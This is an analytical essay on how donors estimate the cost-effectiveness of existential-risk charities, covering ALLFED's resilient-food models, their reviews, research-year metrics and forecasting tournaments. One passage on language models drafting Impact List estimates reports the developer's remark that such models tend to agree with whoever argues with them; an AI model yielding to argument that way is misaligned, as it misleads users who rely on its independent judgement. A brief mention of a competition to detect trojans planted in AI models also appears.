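The huge ratios for the next dollar come from an assumption about how returns fall. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 divided by all the money spent so far. The paper takes this as $1 million for resilient foods, so the next dollar is automatically worth 100 times as much as the 100 millionth. It is also worth about 21 times the average dollar in a $100 million programme. (The paper's text says 5 times, but its table of results agrees with the formula.)

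This figure was soon out of date. *ALLFED*, a forum page about the group, records that the group had received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone by June 2022. If total spending on resilient foods has since reached, say, $5 million, the ratio of 400 falls to 80, even if assumptions about nuclear winter stay the same.

The paper suggests interpreting the high value of the next dollar as value of information, since a little money could show whether spending more is justified. But the model includes no decision that new information could change. It would give the same ratio if the spending produced no information, as long as returns diminished in the same way.

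The ratios for the whole programme are also unstable, though the error may be in the opposite direction. Multiplying the published averages gives about 270 for the survey version and 75 for Sandberg's, far above the 20 and 10 in the table. The most likely cause is the number of AI researchers, which the model draws from a normal distribution. About 5% of the draws fall below 90, and unless the software cuts off the lower end, a few fall very close to zero. Dividing by a number that small makes an additional researcher look extremely valuable, so a few such draws can dominate the average for AI safety. If that is what happened, the table understates how well foods compare with AI safety on the model's own inputs.

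### What a confidence of 84% means

Each round of the simulation draws one cost-effectiveness value for resilient foods and another for AI safety. A confidence of 84% means that resilient foods had the higher value in 84% of the rounds. It does not measure the size of the difference, which a donor who maximises expected value needs to know.

Suppose $1 million spent on foods always removes 2 microprobabilities of risk, while the same sum spent on AI safety has a 90% chance of removing 1 microprobability and a 10% chance of removing 100. Spending on foods does better in 90% of cases, but AI safety is the better use of the money because it removes 10.9 microprobabilities on average, more than five times as much.

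When both quantities are lognormal, the confidence is Φ(ln(*m*₁/*m*₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the medians, σ₁ and σ₂ are the log standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With the paper's ranges, this gives 88% for the 100 millionth dollar in the survey version and 98% in Sandberg's. The reported figures are somewhat lower, at 84% and 93%, because the simulated distributions are not exactly lognormal.

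Greater uncertainty pushes the confidence toward 50% but tends to raise the mean. For the 100 millionth dollar, the paper's survey version gives foods a larger advantage than Sandberg's version does (6 times against 4) but a lower confidence (84% against 93%), because Sandberg chose narrower ranges. A high confidence can therefore reflect an evaluator who was very sure of the inputs, whether or not the evidence justified it.

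The percentages reflect only the uncertainty included in the model. The authors write that doubts about the model's structure, and about whether anyone can predict the far future, significantly reduce their overall confidence. They also found that the ranking would reverse only if the three to five most important inputs were all at their pessimistic ends. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test uses the authors' own ranges. For example, Sandberg's range for the loss after a nuclear war is 5% to 10%, while Buhl's estimate is about 1%.

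The same four authors applied the method to a loss of electricity and industry, which could follow an extreme solar storm, a cyber attack or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The preparations include a shortwave radio network and plans for farming without machinery. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses two versions of the model, one with inputs partly from a poll of conference participants and the other with inputs from one of the authors. Both versions gave at least 99% confidence that the next dollar spent on these preparations would be more cost-effective than spending it on AI safety. For the 30 millionth dollar, confidence was 88% in the version with the poll but only 50% in the other. The advantage at the margin thus depends less on the choice of inputs than the case for a full programme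 does, though this is again largely due to falling returns.

### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023, The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the food paper by Denkenberger and colleagues. The reviewers gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Bates (2023) gave the lowest rating in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, and thought the subject extremely important but the numerical conclusions poorly supported.

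Bates's main complaint was that the model compared food with AI safety rather than with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food would look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety, and if both did harm, the model could still rank one above the other.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, pointed to a chart in the paper that shows absolute effects, and gave a median of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar. They converted this to 500 basis points per billion dollars, but the correct figure is 2,000, or $500,000 per basis point. The absolute figures meet the complaint about presentation but leave open the possibility of harm. The paper sets that possibility aside because both causes might do harm, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to fund either.

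Bates was harshest about the cost of the programme. By Bates's reading, the paper assumes that about $86 million would prevent some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. Bates called this "prima facie absurd" and noted that the model seems to assume that the means of distributing food would survive. The authors replied that their figure covers only research and planning before a disaster, but agreed that it was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

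That concession matters a good deal because if the programme cost $1 billion for the same benefit, its average advantage over AI safety would fall from 20 times to less than 2 times in the survey version, and in Sandberg's version AI safety would have the advantage. The objection about distribution is weaker than it looks, because respondents who doubted that food would reach people could have lowered their estimates of how much preparation would help, though nobody can tell whether they did.

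Bates also questioned the idea of a marginal dollar, because money spent on inventing a food achieves nothing until the last dollar completes the invention. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, and that recent work had already shown which foods were most promising. They are right that parts of the work are useful on their own, since a study that rules out a bad crop is worth having even if no pilot follows. But their reply does not show that returns diminish logarithmically, and Bates noted that they had tested no other curve.

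Bates was also troubled by the lack of discounting. Economists usually give less weight to later costs and benefits, but the model weights them all equally. The authors accepted this as a subject for later work. The omission probably affects the ranking less than Bates feared, because a discount on the distant future would shrink the benefits of food research and AI safety by similar proportions, and the authors expect to spend most of the money within a few years. Discounting would matter greatly in a comparison of either cause with malaria nets.

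Bates pointed out that Sandberg's version amounts to a survey of one person, who is also an author and might have known the other results. The authors replied that he had not seen the survey version's inputs. That may have been true when he chose his numbers, but in an earlier forum post Denkenberger thanked him for reviewing its content, which included the survey averages of the time. The two versions also share a structure, so their agreement shows only that foods come out ahead under both sets of inputs.

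Anca Hanea, who works on expert judgement and risk analysis, gave the score of 80. She asked whether anything might affect both halves of the model, which treats them as independent. The authors agreed that many things could. For example, militaries might put AI in control of nuclear weapons, or a nuclear war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. They left these links out to keep the paper manageable. Hanea also noted that they had not tested other model structures.

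Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his dissertation committee. He said he was not qualified to judge the simulation. He saw this kind of self-advocacy as common and hard to avoid, since people who know a subject well enough to analyse it often depend on it for money. He worried most that a policymaker might mistake 84% for a frequency observed in experiments. He suggested saying "high confidence" instead, though that would also hide how much the number depends on eight questionnaires.

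### Sempere's rerun and CEARCH's policy estimate

For *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere put his own numbers into the version of the model in Denkenberger's forum post, as the journal article had not yet appeared. That version had given 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good in resilient foods than in AI safety, and about 60% for the 100 millionth dollar. Sempere got 50% for the next dollar.

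His inputs gave 15% for $100 million, but he did not endorse that figure and thought the true one was probably higher. He disagreed strongly about the chance of cost overruns and about how much ALLFED's work would help if people used it. He called the original 95% untrustworthy. Yet he found the case for some organisation in this area relatively solid, because even his sceptical inputs gave foods about an even chance of coming out ahead.

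Sempere also had doubts about ALLFED itself. Some colleagues had told him that its work was not of high quality, and he had received no answer when he asked about its budget and staff. He wanted independent experts to judge the research. Denkenberger has since said that Sempere now respects ALLFED more. Sempere's criticism of the inputs does not depend on his opinion of the organisation, and it anticipated what the authors conceded about costs two years later.

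CEARCH's *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* reached a much more favourable result, but for a different activity, persuading governments to prepare for a sudden loss of sunlight. Vasco Grilo, who reviewed the analysis, quotes its result as 32.9 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities, and Denkenberger rounds this to 30. CEARCH assumed that a $1 million campaign would have about a 24% chance of success and that success would reduce the burden of such disasters by 0.35%.

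Those governments would mainly share out food, keep trade going and help farmers adapt. Grilo calculated that, in CEARCH's model, the policies would prevent less than 1% as many deaths if they affected only new food sources. CEARCH therefore recommended that donors prioritise policy advocacy over further research and development at the margin. Its estimate supports ALLFED's work advising governments, but gives little support to pilots of seaweed or industrial sugar.

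In a comment on *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, ALLFED objected that CEARCH had undervalued research, because policy advocates need something to recommend and a wrong recommendation could do damage. ALLFED also argued that new foods could be important in milder disasters. It reasoned that a 1% fall in output raises food prices by around 7%, so being able to produce another 19% of the world's calories would matter to the poor long before everyone faced starvation. CEARCH's author agreed that advocacy depends on research and said that CEARCH's recommendation applied only to the next dollar. The reply leaves open whether the existing research is enough, which a donor to ALLFED would need to know.

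ALLFED and CEARCH also disagreed about how likely nuclear war is. ALLFED suggested an annual chance of up to 1%, while CEARCH used 0.1%, though CEARCH counted only wars with at least 100 detonations that involve China, Russia or the United States. CEARCH's author said the amount of soot mattered far more. Under a more pessimistic assumption about soot, the cooling at the 75th percentile of the model's results rose from 0.66 to 3 degrees.

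Grilo thought the whole estimate was too high and cut it to about 4 times GiveWell's benchmark. The largest part of that cut, a factor of three, is a guess. The estimate had already fallen to about a tenth of its original size during his review, and he expected it to fall further. He also noted that the reviewers and surveyed experts mostly worked on these risks and would tend to overrate their own field, which is a sound reason for caution but doesn't justify a factor of three in particular.

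The original estimate and Grilo's revision both measure healthy years of life, not existential risk, so neither confirms nor refutes the 2022 paper's claim about the long-term future.

### The estimates that AI models drafted for Impact List

In 2026 two language models drafted another estimate. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) announced a website that ranks wealthy donors by the good their gifts do. The site initially classed ALLFED as disaster relief, and Denkenberger asked for a figure closer to the one for AI risk. Lacking time for a new analysis, the developer gave the job to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable with little guidance, and published the transcripts, dated 25 July.

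The first draft covered only lives saved within a century. It started from CEARCH's result and raised the cost per life. Denkenberger preferred about $170 per life, which he got by dividing $5,000, his figure for GiveWell's charities, by 30. The arithmetic is right, and GiveWell does list charities at $4,000 and $5,000 per life saved. But he applied an estimate for policy advocacy to everything ALLFED does. His defence was that the ratings in his own peer-reviewed work are higher than CEARCH's for every part of the group, but a sceptic of that work has no reason to accept this defence.

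He also objected that the draft counted a saved life as 80 years of healthy life, while he said GiveWell uses 30 to 37. Using 80 years more than doubles the cost per life when an evaluator estimates healthy years first and converts them to lives, as CEARCH does. But it need not affect ALLFED's rank, because the site generally defines a life as 80 years. The objection holds only if the site takes other charities' cost per life directly from GiveWell without converting it to 80-year lives.

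A later draft added existential risk, starting from Buhl's estimate of $260 million per basis point, or $2.6 million per microprobability. It assumed that an ordinary donation to a resilient-food organisation achieves a third as much per dollar as her pilots, which raises the cost to $7.8 million. For strong work in the wider field, such as plans for keeping infrastructure running, it halved that effectiveness, which raises the cost to $15.6 million. The site's figure for AI safety is $1.2 million per microprobability.

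The draft's reasons for the factor of three were that Buhl had worked quickly and had modelled a large hypothetical project, not a current donation. Denkenberger replied that ALLFED has received little money, so the next dollar should do more good than the average dollar in Buhl's model. He added that the group now plans much cheaper pilots and expects them to have a similar impact.

His objection to the factor of three holds. A short analysis is a reason for a wider range, but the draft gives no reason to think Buhl's errors made the pilots look better than they were. Her choice of summary probably made them look worse than her own inputs imply, and the draft mentions benefits she left out. Some discount for quick and favourable estimates may be sensible, but the draft doesn't justify a factor of three.

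Pilots now cost less, but it is less clear that a cheap one would have a similar impact. ALLFED (2023) priced a simple greenhouse prototype at $160,000, and ALLFED has since appealed for $30,000 to demonstrate technology for meeting basic needs without infrastructure. A $200,000 project would match Buhl's $260 million per basis point if it reduced risk by 0.08 microprobabilities. Whether it would do so depends on how small tests change what governments prepare. Unlike the larger pilots in Buhl's model, a prototype greenhouse may not persuade anyone that a country could build thousands of them in a year.

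Denkenberger found an inconsistency in how the factor of two was applied. The estimate for this century discounted ALLFED's pilots because CEARCH had evaluated only policy. The estimate for the long term discounted other work, including policy, because Buhl had evaluated only pilots. Policy and pilots were therefore each discounted in one estimate but not the other. There is some justification for discounting work that nobody has assessed, since evaluators tend to examine the most promising projects first. That would apply to ALLFED's work on pandemics and infrastructure, but hardly to both policy and pilots.

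Denkenberger instead proposed treating all of ALLFED's work as about equally cost-effective, because the group tries to move money between projects until they are. This is a fair default for a donor who trusts the group's judgement, but it isn't independent evidence that the judgement is sound. He agreed that the work on pandemics needs its own analysis.

Denkenberger also accepted the drafts' criticism that the ratios for the next dollar in the journal articles were out of date, but he noted that the articles also cover programmes of about $100 million, and that foods are still more cost-effective at that scale. He thought the comparison had changed little since 2021. Far more money will go into AI safety than the $3 billion he had assumed, which lowers the value of another dollar there, and the annual risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen.

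He offered no new calculation, but one change he mentions could have a large effect. If powerful AI arrives soon, it may either destroy humanity or make famine easy to prevent, and in either case preparations for food disasters would stop mattering. Sandberg's version assumes that these preparations stay useful for 75 years. Cutting that to 10 years would reduce the average advantage it gives foods from 10 times to little more than 1.

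The developer promised to enter Denkenberger's suggestions into the models but gave no date. Nobody in the discussion answered his objections about the factors of three and two or gave a revised figure. The developer was also reluctant to automate such revisions, saying that language models tend to agree with whoever is arguing with them.

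## How are groups assessed when no chain to existential risk can be traced?

Critics could dispute ALLFED's numbers because its model has definite steps. A group that publishes papers on AI, trains young researchers or advises members of parliament rarely has such a clear chain from its work to existential risk. An evaluator can count the papers and trainees, but any figure for how much they change the probability of catastrophe is close to invention. Donors still have to choose between such groups, so evaluators have looked for other ways to assess them.

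NunoSempere (the forum name of the researcher Nuño Sempere) reviewed ten estimation strategies for the charity evaluator SoGive, some years before he published the work in 2026. These were his verdicts:

| Strategy | Recommended? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No | Impossible |
| Shapley values | No | Even more impossible |
| Natural experiments | No | Unlikely to be available |
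| Direct estimates of risk reduction | Maybe | Easy to compare, but very speculative |
| Relative values | Maybe | Capture people's intuitions, but slow and opaque |
| Intermediate outputs | Yes | Feasible, though different outputs still need comparing |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Bear directly on the decision to fund |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Not really | They have their own beliefs and constraints |
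| Expert intuition | In moderation | Nothing can replace it soon |
| Impact rubrics | No | Scores are not proportional to value |

Sempere gives direct estimates only a "maybe" because the evaluator ends up quantifying personal beliefs. Other people may not accept the result, and an evaluator who takes the approach far enough may stop trusting it too. He still thinks evaluators can learn something by trying.

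An evaluator who can't trace a group's effect on existential risk can still check whether the group does anything at all, whether it is absurdly inefficient or absurdly cheap for what it achieves, and whether another project is better in every respect. These sanity checks can settle the extreme cases, but most groups that reach a serious funder are probably somewhere in between.

Rubrics, which add up scores on a checklist, are popular with evaluators of other kinds of charity. Sempere objects that a group with twice the score need not be twice as valuable. If each extra point stands for a tenfold difference in impact, a group with 12 points is worth a hundred times as much as one with 10. The rubric ranks them correctly, but a donor who divides money in proportion to the scores gives nearly half of it to the far weaker group.

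### Sempere's review of twelve organisations

Sempere had tried to do better than a rubric in 2021. For each of the twelve organisations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* ("longtermist" means concerned mainly with the long-run future), he listed the questions someone would have to answer to quantify its impact, and gave tentative answers.

One of the twelve was the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which tries to get British politicians to consider people not yet born. Sempere asked whether the group was changing policy or building the capacity to change it, whether it had proposals that ministers could act on, whether lack of money held it back, and what harm it might do. In 2020 it spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee. It had attracted 75 parliamentarians and persuaded the House of Lords to set up a year-long inquiry into how the country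 prepares for risks, but by its own account it had not yet changed government policy.

The group risked putting politicians off the subject with a clumsy first encounter, and its existence might have discouraged someone more capable from starting a better one. Sempere thought an early foothold in parliament was worth those risks and was fairly optimistic about the group.

That verdict is easy to reach because the budget is so small. To match the invented group's $2 million per microprobability, the parliamentary group needed to reduce existential risk by only 0.02 microprobabilities that year. It may well have done so, but an inquiry and a list of 75 names are not enough evidence to tell.

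Sempere did estimate how many researchers' worth of work LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, was responsible for. He assumed that 100 votes on posts represent about two weeks of research. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, which implies 800 weeks, or some 17 years, of research for a site with a staff of about six.

The site looks less efficient after accounting for what would have happened without it. Sempere noted that MIRI employees wrote about a quarter of the most popular posts, and that many posts might have appeared elsewhere. Subtracting that quarter leaves about 13 years of research. If half of the remainder would have appeared anyway, the site added about six years, or one per member of staff. Votes also measure what readers enjoyed, which may have little to do with what reduces risk.

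Sempere had expected to produce estimates like GiveWell's, only far more uncertain, and he thought even those would be useful. For example, if one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good per dollar and another between 0.01 and 1,000, a donor should choose the first even though the ranges overlap. He didn't produce such estimates, because he would have had to resolve the open questions about every organisation and then convert votes, parliamentarians and papers into the same unit.

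One candidate he mentions for that unit is a quality-adjusted research project, but a good project in one field may matter far more than one in another. Another is the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future. In principle, this solves the problem of comparison, but nobody knows how to value an outcome such as a Lords inquiry in microtopias.

He also counted two significant mistakes in his earlier review of 24 grants, and judged that his evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had gone significantly wrong on at least three.

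### Research years as a unit

Intermediate units work best when the groups being compared all produce the same thing. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, compared programmes that draw people into AI safety research, using models that measure output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

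The model adjusts everyone else's work to this standard. It multiplies each participant's hours by weights for role, ability, productivity, the relevance of the subject, and the chance that the person is still in the field, and it discounts research done later. It adds up the result over a career, then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme.

One example is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The Center gave this research a relevance of 10, ten times that of adversarial robustness. It assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their research time on such work and the other half on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It expected the competition to shift a little of their later research toward trojans,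 raising the average to 5.15. Added up across all the entrants and their careers, small changes like this one made up most of the estimated 26 QARYs, for $65,000.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
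| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist's single year counts as 84 because the model assumes ten times the average ability and ten times the standard relevance, which gives 100 before the other adjustments. The "research years" in the table therefore mostly reflect the model's weights, which also count a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one.

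The result for the social event is the most suspect. The Center counted everyone who stayed for more than about five minutes, a little over 300 people, so each supposedly added nearly half a research year. Cheap events with many professors will always do well in a model that assumes a small, lasting change of interests in everyone present. The Center's only evidence on whether this happened was the impressions of people who knew the programmes. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and that plausible views about relevance could change the final impact by more than a factor of 1,000.

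The discount on later research matters most when comparing programmes for students with those for established researchers. The Center treats research done next year as worth 20% less than research done now, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now, which is roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. For someone who expects better AI models to make research 20% more valuable each year, one year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research then. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 26, and under the second, stipends for undergraduates can rank above everything else in the table.

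The unit also gives no credit for the work of officials, lobbyists or politicians, so Global Shield and the parliamentary group would score zero however much they achieved. Similarly, 80,000 Hours tracked the careers people changed after using its advice, but suspected that these changes were only a minority of its impact. Sempere warned in his review that estimating the measurable part and then scaling it up had led him to large errors.

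### The cost of a new researcher

A simpler unit is a person who would not otherwise have become a safety researcher. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated the cost of producing one such researcher. The camp places newcomers in small, mentored teams for a research project lasting a few weeks.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three of the online camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. They then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected. They settled on a rate of 5 to 10%. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Their headline range is $12,000 to $30,000.

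That headline range is too narrow because it pairs the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high rate. A survey of former participants gives another reason for caution. Four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If it converted none of those who did not reply, the rate would be 1.6%, and the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. The career histories suggest that this assumption is probably too pessimistic, but they cannot show what the eight people would have done without the camp, since they applied because they were already interested in AI safety.

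Sempere suggests assessing fellowships by comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. This would help here, but it needs enough rejected applicants, and one former participant recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018. The comparison would be easier at MATS, which was accepting about 15% by the time of the assessment.

Ryan Kidd of MATS said that MATS mainly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, so a count of converts misses much of what it tries to do. Some people also attend both programmes, so the same researcher could be credited to each. One commenter had gone from the camp to MATS and then to a grant for independent research. Kidd also objected to Holton and Yagudin's comparison of the roughly $40,000 cost of creating a researcher with the $80,000 needed to fund an existing one for a year. A new researcher is of little use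 if nobody pays for the research, and he thought mentors were scarcer than money.

The assessment also shows how hard it is to find a disinterested evaluator in a small field. The camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for it, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. The report presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton investigated independently, and the report discloses these connections, but a donor should still prefer an assessment by someone who has no such connections.

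### From research years to existential risk

In the discussion of the assessment, Holton tried converting the camp's results into QARYs, the Center for AI Safety's unit. He assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker pointed out that with a 20% annual discount even an endless career counts as only five years, and that the Center gives engineers very little weight. Holton lowered his estimate to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve that.

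Even 75 is hard to compare with the 170 for funding a talented scientist. Holton assumed that the new researcher would have average ability and do work of standard relevance each year, while the Center assumed that its scientist would be ten times as able and do work ten times as relevant. If the camp's researchers also worked on subjects ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the 75 would become 750, and the camp would look more than four times as cost-effective as funding the scientist.

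Converting any of these figures into a reduction in existential risk requires an estimate of how much risk a research year removes. The rough estimate for a MATS trainee, described earlier, was about 1.6 microprobabilities for an average year of work in AI safety. Applied directly to the Center's figures, it implausibly implies that the social event at NeurIPS lowered the risk by 240 microprobabilities for $5,200, nearly 500 times the reduction the invented group achieves in a year on $1 million.

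Part of the problem is that a QARY is not an ordinary year of AI safety research. If an ordinary year is worth 84 QARYs, like the talented scientist's, the event removes about 3 microprobabilities. That cuts the estimate by a factor of 84, but the cost is still about $180,000 per basis point, which makes the event more than a thousand times as cost-effective as the invented group. Either the event did far less than the Center supposed, or an extra year of research removes much less risk than the average year has so far.

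A credible conversion would therefore have to account for what the next year of research achieves, how likely AI developers are to use it, and whether it could do harm. Holton and Yagudin assume that more safety research is good. NunoSempere is less sure that the field as a whole is good, since it may have drawn ambitious people's attention to how powerful AI could become. He points out that people from the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the field does harm overall, a programme that recruits researchers cheaply may do more harm per dollar than an expensive one.

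### Asking how many times better one thing is than another

Assessors don't need a natural unit if they compare things directly. One assessor might say that grant A is worth five times as much as grant B, and B four times as much as C. With C as the reference, B is worth 4 and A is worth 20. This puts a paper, a training course and a policy campaign on one scale without defining what the scale measures. The forum post *estimating value from pairwise comparisons* gives the example of asking specialists how much more valuable Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* is than a book on intelligent design.

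Asking for more comparisons than the scale needs can expose inconsistencies. For example, the same assessor's earlier answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, but when asked directly, the assessor might say 50 times. A simple remedy is to choose the values that fit all three answers as closely as possible on a logarithmic scale, which here makes A worth about 37 times as much as C and B about 5.4 times as much. However, the fitted values alone don't show that the assessor's answers were inconsistent.

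In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) asked six researchers he respected to compare 15 very different research documents. The researchers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that includes many donors in this field. Each spent one to two hours using an app that presented the documents in pairs. Their answers differed greatly from one another, and the same person's answers also varied when similar comparisons came in a different form.

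One measure of the disagreement is the gap between the most and least valuable documents on each person's scale. Fin Moorhouse's gap was 5.1 orders of magnitude, meaning he rated the best document about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about four trillion times. The average across the six people was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. A single document that someone considers nearly worthless can greatly widen the range, but a funder who will reject it anyway doesn't need to know whether it is a million or a trillion times worse than the best. Disagreement near the top of the list matters much more for decisions. The inconsistency within each person's answers is harder to excuse. These six people thought about research for a living, yet NunoSempere took the results as a sign that people in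 effective altruism may have rather undeveloped views about what different projects are worth.

More time and discussion might bring the answers closer together, but agreement would not make them accurate. The comparisons also give only relative values, so to express the scale in basis points, someone would have to know how much risk at least one item removes. The values of the other items could then be calculated from the comparisons.

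### Relying on grantmakers

Most funders make little use of these methods and instead ask experienced people which groups deserve money. Grantmakers may know things that a group cannot publish, such as how officials responded to its advice in private, and they can weigh considerations that no model includes. NunoSempere accepts that the field cannot do without their judgement any time soon, but he worries that they sometimes spend too little time on it. He says the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, tends to spend about an hour on each one. He admits that he disagrees with the fund's emphasis on technical AI research, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

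Sempere himself relied on a funder's judgment when he reviewed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. He found its testimony to Congress thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected policy. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given the centre $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021, and he took this continued support as evidence that the work was valuable. Without it, he would have been unsure whether funding the centre compared well with the alternatives.

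This is reasonable if the funder has looked closely, but it fails when funders are all watching one another. Each may decline to fund a good project because it assumes the others know something bad about the project. Two funders with the same favourite project may also both wait, each hoping the other will pay so that it has more money for its own second choice.

In July 2023 a forum thread, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, asked why donors had to take grantmakers on trust when GiveWell publishes its reasons for recommending health charities. Ozzie Gooen, who works on tools for estimation, replied that a few large funders supply most of the money, while evaluators such as GiveWell mainly serve small donors. The replies also said that few capable people wanted the job and that the field's friendliness discouraged candid criticism. A writer known as Larks had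 published a long annual review of AI safety organisations for years. He found the work painful and was never sure how many people it helped, though some donors later told him it had helped them.

Another participant, Jason, argued that an evaluator works best when charities have a track record and steady programmes, the field changes slowly, and good groups are short of money. He thought few of these conditions held for longtermist work. ALLFED's later budget cut counts against his point about money. His point about the pace of change is still persuasive, since a review of an AI safety group can be out of date within a year or two.

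The sharpest dispute was over whether published numbers would help anyone. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund a well-run evaluator. He argued that in global health, the quality of the reasoning behind a programme can be a poor guide to how much good it does, so people need numbers. He thought ten hours of work on each of his own rough estimates could make them much less uncertain. CEvans replied that the crucial inputs would remain so uncertain that a final figure would mislead non-expert donors. They might anchor on one evaluator's worldview, or favour causes like climate change because they are easier to measure than AI.

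Buhl's study of food pilots took about as long as Larsen proposed, so it is a fair test of the proposal. The study's very wide interval supports CEvans's doubts about the final figure. But the study also gave readers specific inputs to argue about, so Larsen is right that even a poor estimate can show where people disagree.

Stuart Buck went further than CEvans, saying that without feedback, anyone can justify any grant by adjusting the probabilities. This is a serious objection to treating the result as evidence, but grantmakers who don't write down probabilities have the same freedom, and outsiders are less likely to notice when they use it.

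Several people proposed compromises. The user who had asked the question suggested rating groups on their research quality and workplace culture, and leaving donors to decide which problems matter most. Jason doubted that many fields have an agreed standard for good research. Founders Pledge was already evaluating some groups, and its researcher Tom Barnes placed its methods between rules of thumb and GiveWell's full models. CEvans wanted charities to publish their own rough calculations, so that donors could see what each group believes and what it would count as success. ALLFED had done this, which allowed its critics to find the doubtful inputs. But groups have an incentive to choose flattering numbers, so donors would still need an independent check, which is much of what a public evaluator would provide.

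## Which assumptions move the estimated risk reduction most?

The invented group's cost of $2 million per microprobability could be wrong by a large factor. Two groups of forecasters disagree about the baseline risk from AI by a factor of about eight, and a group's estimated effect changes in proportion to that baseline. A donor's view of how much others have already spent on a problem, or of how far to trust a promising estimate, can change the estimated cost tenfold or more. Including the possibility that the group's work does harm can change the estimate from a reduction in risk to an increase.

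### Baseline risk

In the invented group's chain of estimates, the baseline risk is 1,000 microprobabilities, and a year's work removes one part in 2,000 of it. If that proportion stays fixed, doubling the baseline doubles the risk reduction and halves the cost per microprobability removed.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of such risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast the chance of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and other causes. Some were specialists, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They argued in teams and revised their answers. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-run forecasts.

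The institute and Rose Hadshar report that superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. (The question counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.) The table applies these forecasts to an AI group with the invented group's budget of $1 million and the same proportional effect on its target risk:

| Forecasters | Median risk | Reduction, in microprobabilities | Cost per microprobability |
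|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.9 | $530,000 |
| 29 AI experts | 3% | 15 | $67,000 |
| The 16 superforecasters best at predicting others | 0.088% | 0.44 | $2.3 million |
| The 5 AI experts best at predicting others | 0.24% | 1.2 | $830,000 |

The choice between causes depends less on whose forecasts a donor uses. For extinction from nuclear war, the superforecasters' median was 0.074%, and a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median as 0.55%. In both sets of forecasts, extinction from AI is about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. But Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over a century are 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100.

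Both groups' figures are open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so people already worried about existential risk may have been more likely to join as experts. The superforecasters' record covers only short periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI.

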